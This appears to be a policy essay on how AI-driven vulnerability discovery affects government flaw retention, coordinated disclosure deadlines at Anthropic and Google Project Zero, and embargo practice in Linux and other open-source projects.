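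The Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue as a finished exploit rather than rediscovering the flaw, so it made no difference how hard the flaw had been to find. The risk of theft therefore has to be added to the risk of rediscovery. If outsiders find a flaw at rate λ and thieves or leakers expose it at rate θ, the chance that it gets out within T years is 1 − e^(−(λ+θ)T). At RAND's slow rate of discovery, an illustrative 5% annual risk of theft would raise the chance over two years from 11% to about 20%. Even a flaw that nobody else could find could still be stolen, and one theft can expose a whole stockpile at once.

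### Shorter lives and cheaper replacements

When Aitel and Tait wrote, finding a flaw was hard and turning it into a dependable exploit was harder. Both have become easier, which affects an agency in several ways.

An agency that needs two years to prepare an exploit can expect little use from it if others find flaws quickly. In RAND's records, the average life of a flaw was 6.9 years. If others discover flaws at a constant rate, the agency would get about five years of use on average from each flaw it found, counting those exposed during preparation as zero. If others find a third of flaws within 90 days, the average life falls to 222 days, and a two-year preparation leaves about eight days of use on average. If AI cut the preparation to two months, the agency would get about 170 days. These estimates understate the agency's use because they assume that every discovery leads to a fix, while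 a hostile finder may keep the flaw secret.

Faster preparation weakens the objection to short retention periods. An agency that can put a flaw to use within two months no longer needs permission to keep it for two years to recover its costs. However, a fix could still expose past operations, because a target can search its old traffic for signs of the exploit no matter how long the agency took to develop it.

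Cheaper discovery also lets an agency stockpile flaws for less money and, if it reports one, find another way into the same product for less. Aitel and Tait's complaint that each disclosure drains public funds at "a massive rate" therefore carries less weight now. Keeping a flaw exposes the public to a risk that rises with the rate of rediscovery, while reporting it ends that risk for users who install the fix. So the case for disclosing a flaw is stronger when the flaw is cheap to replace.

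This applies less to the rare flaw that gives access to an important target and has no substitute. Agencies are also most likely to think that nobody else can find this kind of flaw, but widely available models make that belief harder to hold. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. British and American government testers found it well behind the best models at cyber tasks, yet a researcher had already used it to find new flaws in real software. People who run such a model on their own machines can also look for zero-days without an AI company monitoring them.

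A government may still have access to a better model than its rivals and so find flaws that they cannot, but only until their models catch up. An agency that withheld a flaw because of this lead would have to judge how long the lead would last. That period would be much shorter and less certain than the years for which the exploits RAND studied survived.

AI also lets an agency partly test whether others could find a flaw. Before deciding whether to withhold it, the agency could run the best publicly available models on the same software. If they find the flaw, the agency has good reason to report it. If they don't, the result is weaker evidence, because a rival may have a better model or know where to look, but it is still more evidence than the VEP's board had in 2017.

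### Scarcer flaws and the pressure to use them early

On this view, AI may make retention less useful only while replacement flaws are easy to find. If defenders use AI to find and fix most of the flaws in widely used software, the remaining ones will be harder to find and more valuable. Agencies with the best models and the most computing power would then have an advantage in finding them, and would be more reluctant to report what they had.

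Most of the findings Anthropic has reported to open-source projects still have no known fix, and many organisations run software that they seldom update. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects that AI may in the near term bring back an era when flaws in widely used software caused most of the trouble. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm spread so fast that the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. Flaws that a worm can use are among the most dangerous for a government to retain, as WannaCry showed.

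During a clean-up, anyone who holds a flaw has a reason to use it before someone else fixes it. Suppose an agency can use a flaw only once, either now or in a year. At RAND's slow rate, the flaw has a 94% chance of still being secret in a year, so waiting makes sense if the later operation would be worth about 6% more. If others find a third of flaws within 90 days, the chance falls to 19%, and the later operation would have to be worth more than five times as much as using the flaw now. A government saving a flaw for a war might instead spend it on routine spying, and a criminal group might attack thousands of companies at once instead of a few.

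The pressure to use flaws quickly should ease once the easy ones are gone. For a hard flaw, with a 6.7% chance of rediscovery in 90 days, waiting a year makes sense if the value of using it rises by about a third. The pressure is therefore strongest while defenders are still finding flaws quickly and holders cannot tell which of their own will be found next. A government that reported its easier flaws during this period would protect the public and give up little, since it was likely to lose them soon anyway.

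### Changing the equities process

The VEP handles flaws one at a time, and AI may find too many for that. Aitel and Tait estimated in 2016 that properly understanding hundreds of flaws a year would take a staff of thousands of experts. A government that searched on a scale close to Project Glasswing's could not have a dozen agencies vote on every finding.

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the large number of flaws AI will find "demands changes" to how the United States decides which ones to retain for offensive operations. Its subtitle refers to moving beyond the VEP altogether. Both authors have dealt with the subject in government, and Daniel was the White House official who publicly defended the process after Heartbleed. They also point out that the push for disclosure came partly from inside the NSA, whose own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they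 wanted to tell the vendor.

Critics had already called for shorter retention, more frequent reviews, agreed standards for assessing flaws and a role for the private sector, according to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. The case for more frequent reviews is now especially strong. If others find a third of flaws within 90 days, they will have found most of them before the board's yearly review. Reviewing every 90 days would take more work, but the board could review only the flaws that public models had not found and disclose the rest by default.

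Aitel and Tait thought that reporting single flaws did little for security because hackers could easily find others, but even they allowed that the argument for disclosure might be stronger if the NSA gave vendors hundreds at a time. AI makes reporting on that scale practical. It also makes a single report more useful than it was in 2016, because a vendor can use a model to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. An agency that reports one flaw therefore risks losing others it has kept in the same program.

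### A clearinghouse in Washington and a reporting rule in Beijing

The US government has meanwhile begun to collect AI-found flaws for repair. The White House created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the news site Forkast, the Treasury leads it, and the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) take part. It is meant to coordinate AI-driven scanning and decide which flaws need attention first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes it as one of several new channels for companies to share information about flaws that advanced models find.

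*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, warned in June that a federal clearinghouse could either support coordinated disclosure or quietly compete with it, depending on how officials set it up. The NSA's involvement adds to that concern because the agency also exploits flaws. Its expertise would help sort urgent flaws from trivial ones, but companies may hesitate to share an unfixed flaw with it unless they are sure the report will lead to a fix.

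Experts also considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, August 2026). By 8 September the government had narrowed its plans, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

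Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products there to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Vendors usually need much longer than that to produce a fix, so the ministry can learn of a flaw while users are still exposed, without having to find it itself.

Supporters of US retention can cite this rule. Aitel and Tait had warned that when the NSA reports a flaw to a company such as Microsoft, foreign governments may learn of it by hacking the team that writes the fix. Where the Chinese rule applies, the Chinese government may not need to hack anyone, because the vendor has to report the flaw to it. Disclosure could then reveal the flaw to a rival that didn't already know about it.

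But China would have only until users installed the fix, typically weeks or months. If the NSA keeps the flaw and China finds it independently, China can use it until somebody else reports it or the NSA changes its mind. The reporting rule is a real argument for keeping quiet about a flaw that others are unlikely to find, but China probably doesn't need the vendor's report to learn of one that a public model can find in an afternoon.

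## The view that flaws should be kept private for a shorter time

Someone who reports a flaw to the software's maintainer has given up exploiting it, so the main reason left for secrecy is to protect users until a fix exists. In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, two of the largest finders of flaws, decided that the traditional 90 days of secrecy was too long for this purpose.

### Anthropic's new deadlines

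Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, sets a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic will publish the full technical details 30 days after a fix is released, instead of 45. The details of a severe flaw fixed on day 29 therefore stay private until day 59, while a severe flaw still unfixed on day 30 normally becomes public then. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.

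Anthropic argues that the old deadlines rested on two assumptions that no longer hold: that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, and that people had to write fixes at human speed. The company reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figure, and says models can now help write fixes.

Rediscovery makes waiting more dangerous, but a 30-day deadline protects users only if maintainers can meet it. If others find a third of flaws within 90 days, releasing the fix on day 30 instead of day 90 reduces the expected time that someone else knows of an unfixed flaw from 16 days to two. If the fix still takes 90 days, attackers have 60 days to use the published flaw before the fix is out.

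Anthropic allows several exceptions to its new deadlines. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maintainer has seven days, as before. Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The deadlines also do not cover findings that no human has reviewed.

Maintainers' severity ratings can also change the deadline, because Anthropic generally accepts them when the two disagree. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3%. If that pattern continues, about two in five flaws could move from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day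 one.

### Google's slower change

Project Zero announced a change three days before Anthropic did. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaces the 90+30 policy with a single deadline that runs from the day a flaw is reported, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028.

Silvanovich dropped the extra 30 days after a fix because attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. At first, though, some details will come out later than before. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, the details will come out on day 90 instead of day 77. Vendors that finish late will have less time between the fix and the release of details. If they fix a flaw on day 85, the details will come out five days later instead of 30.

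A fixed deadline also saves Project Zero the work of agreeing with a vendor on whether a flaw counts as fixed, which often took several messages. This matters more now that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

Before changing the policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main worry was that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair process. Vendors might also fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones that had no such deadline, or decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that delaying disclosure still has some short-term benefit and chose to reduce the deadline in steps.

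Google and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich gives every flaw the same deadline because severity affects how much damage an attack does, not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That seems right about rediscovery. A severe flaw does more harm whether attackers find it during the embargo or the finder publishes it without a fix. In Bugcrowd's older figures, others rediscovered the most severe flaws less often. Anthropic's two deadlines make more sense as a way to tell busy maintainers what to fix first.

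Project Zero had already made its reports less secret. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team and Big Sleep would name the affected product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice contains no technical details, but someone with an AI bug finder could use it to choose which product to search.

Not every large finder has shortened its deadline. In September 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still gave vendors 120 days, and set deadlines of 30 to 90 days only when an earlier fix had proved faulty.

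### Embargoes of a few days

In May, the blogger Jeff Kaufman had argued for much shorter embargoes in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), using an example from Linux. After a flaw called Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes were insufficient and shared another patch the same day. Kim followed a common Linux practice, posting the code change openly but explaining its importance only to a closed list of security engineers, who agreed to say nothing for a few days. Someone outside the list noticed the change, recognised its importance and made that public, which ended the embargo.

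Kaufman thinks AI undermines this kind of quiet fixing because a model can cheaply check every public code change. Kaufman gave the change to three models, and all of them identified it as a security fix. Given only the altered lines, one model classified it as definitely a security fix, one as probably and one as probably not. Kaufman ran each test once and had no control group, so the result shows only that such checks are possible.

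A long embargo also seemed to offer little protection in this case, because another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim. Kaufman added that an embargo can make a problem seem less urgent and limits who can help fix it. Kaufman therefore favoured very short embargoes that get shorter over time, and expected AI to help defenders do useful work in a time that would once have been too short.

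The nine-hour gap is probably not typical, because Copy Fail had just drawn attention to the problem and made two people unusually likely to look in the same place. An outsider also broke the embargo by reading the public patch, which could happen during an embargo of any length. Kaufman's point that embargoes limit who can help applies more widely, especially when a fix needs work from people outside the original project.

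### Giving some organisations a head start

Some flaws affect so many products that the maintainer's fix is only the beginning. OpenAI proposed a plan for these on 21 October 2026, based on its two-month response to flaws in the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
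2. Affected organisations get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, for instance, while a security company writes rules to block attacks.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its publication are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the fix.

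Under the plan, maintainers have the final say over who learns of a flaw first. They should consider what an organisation can protect, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation receives only the information its job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for or a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

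Early notice shortens the time users are unprotected after release, but each additional organisation notified could leak the flaw. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. OpenAI asked for advice on this trade-off and on how long disclosure windows should be. Its response to the PHP flaws took about twice as long as Anthropic's new deadline for severe flaws, so the most widespread flaws may often need an exception to such a deadline.

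### A stockpile that nobody intended

The main objection to shorter deadlines is that maintainers cannot fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Garrity examined Anthropic's public records in early September 2026 and counted 26,153 findings, of which about 23,600 had not reached a maintainer. By 2 November the total had risen to 37,966, of which nearly 33,000 were still unreported.

Many of the unreported findings may not be real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the total includes every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. But outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of those reviewed. The gap of about 4,100 between confirmed and sent findings is a better guide to how many real flaws are waiting to be reported, although it includes some duplicates and flaws others had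 already reported. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the flaws that it and its partners have confirmed.

Garrity questioned the high confirmation rate, partly because Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws entries that it replaces with edited versions. The experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL project, is a better reason for caution. Of five findings that Mythos Preview reported in cURL, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

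Even so, Anthropic holds a stockpile of real flaws, though it does not intend to use them. Users of the affected software are as exposed to rediscovery as they would be if an intelligence agency were keeping the flaws secret. If others found a third of the 4,100 flaws within 90 days, they would have nearly 1,400 that the maintainers might not know about.

A thief could also take many reports at once. The public ledger reveals little before disclosure because it shows only a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets people check later that Anthropic has not changed the record. But Anthropic and its six partner firms still need readable reports to do their work.

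Shorter disclosure deadlines do not limit how long a flaw can stay in this queue, because the deadline is counted from the day Anthropic sends the report. A flaw that waits five months for review and then gets a 30-day deadline can still be secret for six months. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and expected such cases to become more common as the unreported findings aged.

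There is a second backlog, of flaws that maintainers know about but have not fixed. By 2 November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, but the company knew of only 629 fixes. The dashboard had shown 421 fixes when Garrity examined it about two months earlier, so the count rose by 208 while the list of findings grew by about 11,800. Some reports were too recent for a fix to be likely, and maintainers do not always announce fixes. Even so, these figures give little support to Anthropic's claim that faster fixes justify a shorter deadline.

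Some severe flaws have passed the existing 90-day deadline without being fixed or made public, and Anthropic is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Perhaps the maintainers could not fix them in time. They may also have felt little pressure, because Anthropic had let the deadline pass without publishing. If so, enforcing the deadline could matter as much as shortening it.

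### Why cheaper patches may not clear the backlog

Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that AI's ability to write patches may not shrink the backlog, because writing the patch is often a small part of the work. Maintainers also have to check what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions, schedule a release and help customers upgrade. Recent AI systems have produced plausible patches for more than 80% of flaws in research tests, but those tests use bugs that someone has already located and described, which are the easiest kind to fix. Sistany acknowledges that nobody has published a cost breakdown showing how much of the work is patch writing.

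Sistany recommends measuring "remediation coverage", the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. Maintainers usually fix the easiest flaws first, so the remaining flaws tend to be in a program's basic design or in the trust between its components. These are often valuable to attackers because so much depends on the faulty part. But some dangerous flaws can be easy to fix, such as a memory error in code that reads untrusted files.

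If Sistany is right, the flaws most likely to miss a 30-day deadline will include some of the worst ones to publish without a fix. Anthropic's policy allows more time for exceptionally complex repairs, but the company would have to use that exception often.

Sistany supports the argument with Verizon's figures on how organisations install fixes. In 2025, organisations fully dealt with 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. These figures show that organisations do not always respond quickly to urgent flaws, but they do not measure how fast a maintainer could write a fix.

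Sistany also gives a reason to keep some deadline. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report flaws in their products that attackers are using, but not flaws they have found and decided to fix later. Its requirements to fix flaws do not begin until December 2027. For now, the threat of publication is one of the few outside pressures on a company to fix a known flaw when it would rather wait.

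### Help for maintainers

To ease the pressure on maintainers, Anthropic sends guidance with every report and includes a proposed patch or temporary protection where it can. In the first week of OpenAI's Patch the Planet, maintainers accepted more than half of the proposed code changes. Such help saves the most time on simple flaws, while design flaws need more than a patch that passes the tests.

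Anthropic also agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. This protects volunteers from getting too many reports at once but leaves some flaws in the queue longer. If a project has 100 flaws and can take five reports a week, Anthropic will send the last ones after about 19 weeks. With the 30-day deadline added, those flaws could stay secret for more than five months. Flaws that attackers are already using skip the queue.

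A free service called OSS Scanner regularly checks the code of important open-source projects with Anthropic's strongest models and sends the results straight to the maintainers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, notes that projects must opt in and that nobody reviews the reports first. Maintainers therefore learn about flaws sooner but have to identify the false alarms themselves. Anthropic has also offered eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude, which could help them do this.

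The new deadlines do not apply to these unreviewed findings, and Zorz could not find out which deadline does. Most of the findings Anthropic had reported by November had not gone through an outside firm. If Anthropic's own staff do not review similar findings in 2027, most of its reports could fall outside the policy.

### How fast maintainers would have to be

The right deadline depends on how many maintainers would meet it. Suppose that all of them take 90 days under a 90-day deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, a share q finish on day 30 and the rest still take 90 days, with their flaws public for the last 60. If others find a third of flaws within 90 days and attackers can use a published flaw immediately, the expected number of exposed days under the shorter deadline is about

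2q + 62(1 − q).

The longer deadline gives 16 exposed days, so the shorter one is better only if at least 77% of maintainers finish on day 30. At RAND's slow rate of rediscovery, the required share is 99%. The share also rises if publication makes attacks more common. If each day after publication does ten times as much harm as a day of secret use, about 98% of maintainers have to meet the shorter deadline even at the fast rate.

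Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether maintainers could do this. The most useful would be the share of reports fixed by day 30, 45, 60 and 90, with separate results for large companies and volunteer projects and for simple and complex flaws. The figures would also need to count reports that remain unfixed. Sistany cites a Qualys analysis of Verizon's data in which the median time to close a flaw stayed at nine days while the workload grew by 78%. That median covered only closed flaws, so it did not reflect the fall in the share that organisations closed.

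The new policies make it possible to measure how much a deadline speeds up repairs. Anthropic could compare flaws it reported in December 2026, with a 90-day deadline, to similar flaws it reported in January 2027, with a deadline of 30 or 45 days. Google could do the same each time its deadline gets shorter. These comparisons would need accurate dates for when each flaw was discovered, reported and fixed, but Garrity found that Anthropic's ledger, which the company updated in bulk, did not show when it had revealed each finding.

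## The view that flaws found by AI should be treated as already public

Even a 30-day deadline is based on the assumption that a few weeks of secrecy protect users. In April 2026 some open-source maintainers began to doubt this for flaws found with AI. They argued that if anyone with the same model can find the same flaw, a private report does little except slow the repair.

### The argument on the oss-security list

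Jeremy Stanley handles vulnerability reports for OpenStack, software for running cloud data centres. On 28 April Stanley (2026) started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list. OpenStack was getting a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw these people reported, which would make an embargo pointless.

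Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed the same day, writing that maintainers should expect a model to give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, and should therefore consider flaws found by LLMs "already publicly known". Attackers can use the same model to find those flaws.

Stanley also worried that AI companies might train their models on what developers typed while fixing a secret flaw, and so reveal the flaw to other users. This seems a smaller risk because, as Greg Dahlman (2026) pointed out, the list's rules limit embargoes to 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model. Bachmeyer still advised against using cloud models for embargoed work, because a service that held details of many unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers.

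Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland questioned whether similar questions get similar answers. Gutmann (2026) had found that Claude produced at least some different results each time it ran the same query. A single run by someone else is therefore less likely to find a given flaw, but repeated runs will find more flaws. If each run has a chance r of finding a given flaw, n independent runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. For example, if each run has a 5% chance, 50 runs have a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once.

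Willy Tarreau (2026), a long-standing Linux kernel maintainer, thought persistence mattered more than the strength of the model. Tarreau argued that embargoes now worked against security because a determined person could run a small model several times and help it dig further. Other maintainers, including Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat and Douglas Bagnall (2026) of the file-sharing program Samba, were already seeing duplicate reports.

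Dahlman objected that how someone found the flaw matters, because running a small open-weight model on a Mac Mini is very different from Anthropic spending tens of thousands of dollars on a search. Dahlman also doubted that dropping embargoes would speed up repairs, because treating every report as an emergency interrupts the people who write the fixes.

Stanley replied the next day with practical reasons for publishing reports as soon as they arrived. Handling so many in private was leading people to break embargoes by accident. Developers were also using public AI services to fix embargoed flaws, and many resisted being told to stop. If reports were public, more people could help. But colleagues had told Stanley that AI services were slow and expensive, so calling a flaw trivial to find with AI amounted to saying that anything can be found with enough time and money. Stanley settled for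 avoiding embargoes "unless necessary".

A company called ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, and complained when the project made a serious one public under this policy. ROI AI (2026) said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. It also doubted that duplicates were common, since nobody had called any of its reports a duplicate. Bachmeyer was unimpressed, partly because the company was writing from a sales address and partly because many projects no longer answer bad reports. One company's experience with one project is weak evidence about duplicates either way. The complaint about publication is harder to dismiss, because a project that drives reporters away loses reports of flaws it would not have found itself.

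### The Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs

On 20 May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) told the list that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree with Stanley. His examples were the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses.

Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* policy, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". Tarreau proposed this rule in *Documentation* (2026), a set of changes posted on 9 May. The security team's reason is that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should describe the bug publicly but hold back the reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers it, until a maintainer asks for it privately.

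Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, endorsed the change on 17 May. AI-detected bugs were "pretty much by definition not secret", he wrote in an announcement reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026). Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks ago. The private list made this worse because reporters could not see what others had sent. Reports to the list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day over two years, according to Tarreau's figures, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...*.

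Torvalds argued that secrecy no longer keeps these bugs from attackers and that it wastes maintainers' time. The second argument would hold even if no attacker ever found the same bugs. Duplicate reports are good evidence of wasted time but weaker evidence that attackers are finding the same bugs, because they come from people who chose to report what they found.

Kernel developers never offered long embargoes. Once a fix for a private report is ready, they can delay its release by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The larger change for AI-found bugs is that the public learns about them before a fix exists. Withholding the reproducer gives some protection, but perhaps not much, because AI tools can often write one, according to the same policy.

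### Quiet fixes and full disclosure

Torvalds disliked embargoes long before AI could find bugs. In a 2008 discussion, *[stable] Linux 2.6.25.10*, he wrote that embargoes did not work and that security bugs were just "normal bugs", which developers should fix as soon as possible. He also thought that making a fuss about security turned the people who found security bugs into heroes, while those who fixed ordinary bugs got less credit.

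This differs from full disclosure, which is meant to warn users. Torvalds (2008) published the fix without saying that it closed a security hole, because mentioning the hole in the public change log would have invited "script kiddies", or unskilled attackers, to try to exploit it. Anyone could read the corrected code, but they had to work out why it mattered.

One critic replied to Torvalds that the worst security bugs let an attacker break the kernel's protections completely, and that developers could fix a bug quickly and still tell people how serious it was. In 2026, Tarreau described removing unneeded details from the notes on each fix. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this hid important changes from people who build products on the kernel and have no time to study every change. Demi Marie Obenour (2026) answered that kernel developers expect everyone to install the next release, but that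 even waiting for a release had become too slow.

European law may eventually make quiet fixes easier to notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior kernel maintainer, expected that from December 2027 many open-source projects would have to report to the EU the security problems they had fixed, which would give distributors a list to follow.

AI also makes it harder to hide the purpose of a fix, as Kaufman's small test suggested. Attackers who use AI models may understand a quiet fix sooner than the users who need to install it. Under an older version of the kernel's *Security bugs*, reports went to a private list, and the first public sign of a flaw was usually the fix. Under the new rule for AI-found bugs, a public report may come first, which is much closer to full disclosure.

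### Valsorda's argument about outside reports

Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer who once led the security team for Google's Go programming language, asked instead what maintainers owe the people who report flaws. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), published on 23 June, starts from a rule that helps maintainers stay sane. They can treat any suggestion or bug report from a stranger as a gift, and are free to ignore it.

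Valsorda used to teach new team members that vulnerability reports were the exception. A researcher who reported a flaw privately gave the project insight that few people could supply, and time to release a fix before attackers had an exploit. In return, the maintainers owed the researcher a prompt reply, an investigation and public credit.

Valsorda thinks AI has removed the reasons for this exchange. Models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them without outside help. Confidentiality is less useful because attackers can find flaws with their own models. The bottleneck is deciding which of many possible flaws are real, and outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. Valsorda considers outside reports about as noisy as a model's raw output. He therefore thinks maintainers should spend their time sorting findings, fixing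 the real flaws quickly and preventing new ones, perhaps by having a model check every code change.

Valsorda found this uncomfortable. When cURL stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month, Valsorda first thought the project had gone too far, but a few days later could no longer defend answering reports as the best way to protect users.

The argument about insight is stronger than the one about confidentiality. Valsorda notes that attackers probably face the same problem of sorting real flaws from false ones. If so, an attacker with a thousand possible flaws does not know which ones to pursue, and a maintainer's public confirmation that one is real would save them a lot of work. Secrecy can therefore still have value even when the attacker's own model has already listed the flaw.

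ROI AI described doing something similar for defense, using models to search public bug reports, code reviews and comments for security details that engineers accidentally revealed.

### Three policies that need different evidence

Calling AI-found flaws "already public" can lead to at least three policies, and a project can adopt any of them without the others. It can fix flaws in public without an embargo, publish them before a fix exists, or stop giving outside reports special treatment.

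Tarreau's practice in April was to fix flaws in public without an embargo. The maintainer leaves out unnecessary details and releases the fix as soon as it is ready. Even ROI AI, which called it careless to publish reports, called this reasonable. This approach makes sense if waiting for an agreed date does more harm than good. The main drawback is that distributors and large operators lose their advance notice, though Bagnall argued that it still helps if they all release the fix at the same time.

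Publishing a report before there is a fix requires much stronger evidence, because it tells every attacker about the flaw. Bachmeyer defended working in public, arguing that embargoes slow repairs and that maintainers cannot know who else has used the same tool. How much repair time publication must save to justify the risk depends on how quickly others would find the same flaw.

Suppose a private repair takes seven days. If others find a third of flaws within 90 days, an outsider will know about the flaw for an average of 0.11 days, or less than three hours, before the fix. Publishing immediately would reduce this exposure only if it produced a fix in less time than that. But if others find half of all flaws within a single day, and every finder is hostile, the average exposure during the private repair is 5.6 days. Publishing then helps if it shortens the repair by about a day and a half.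 If only one finder in ten is hostile, the average exposure falls to 1.5 days, and publishing would help only if it produced a fix within that time.

The same-day duplicates seen in the kernel could justify publishing some reports there, if publishing brings help that speeds up the fix, but they don't justify the same rule for a project where duplicates take months to appear.

Valsorda's suggestion to end special treatment mostly concerns how maintainers use their time. A project could stop promising quick replies and still keep every report private, or publish every report and still answer each one the same day. The suggestion depends on the project's own searches finding the same flaws. A project that ignores outside reports and never runs a model itself leaves the flaws in place.

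### Which AI-found flaws are easy for others to find

Bachmeyer's inference is strongest for flaws that a short prompt to a widely available model will find. Many people are running such prompts on popular software, and some are probably attackers.

The view is weaker when the search needed a restricted model, a long run or expert help. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, came out of a thousand runs of a model that few outsiders could use. A low computing cost can also be misleading. An expert directed Kues's $25 WordPress search, and someone with less skill might have spent the same money and found nothing.

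People who treat all AI-found flaws as public would probably reply that these barriers do not last. Tarreau expects persistence to make up for a weaker model. Valsorda concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects open-weight ones to catch up in one to three months. That may underestimate the gap in security work, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put at about half a year in October 2026. Either delay would usually leave time for a 30-day embargo on a flaw that only a restricted model could find, but not if the flaw had already waited unreported in Anthropic's queue for months.

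Tarreau's point about persistence also doesn't show that attackers will find the particular flaw under embargo. An attacker who keeps running a small model will probably find some way into a large program, but it may be through a different flaw. Dahlman thought the supply of vulnerabilities was almost uncountable. If so, attackers can succeed with flaws they find themselves while many embargoed ones stay secret.

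Tim Shephard of ROI AI, in a message included in Markus Klyver's (2026) post to the thread, accepted that attackers have the same tools but drew a more cautious conclusion. He wanted shorter exposure and more work to remove old weaknesses before anyone could exploit them.

Maintainers can test whether a public model finds a flaw without hints, and so can an agency deciding whether to keep the flaw secret. The test should cover the whole program, because pointing the model at the faulty file removes much of the search an attacker would have to do. It also needs many runs, because if each run has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time.

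Bug reporters could make this easier by stating which model they used, what they asked it, how many runs it took and how much they guided it. The kernel's rule currently depends only on whether they used AI, so it treats a bug found with a single prompt the same as one found in a $20,000 search.

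## The view that secrecy before a fix now matters more

Duplicate reports led some maintainers to give up on embargoes. Douglas Bagnall was also seeing duplicates at Samba, but argued that simultaneous patching had become more important because AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a fix or an announcement. Bagnall thought this was true at least for opportunistic attackers with little skill. If one Linux distributor releases a fix on Monday and another on Thursday, attackers can use the first release to work out how to attack the second distributor's users before Thursday. Bagnall was defending coordinated fixes more than secrecy about the details.

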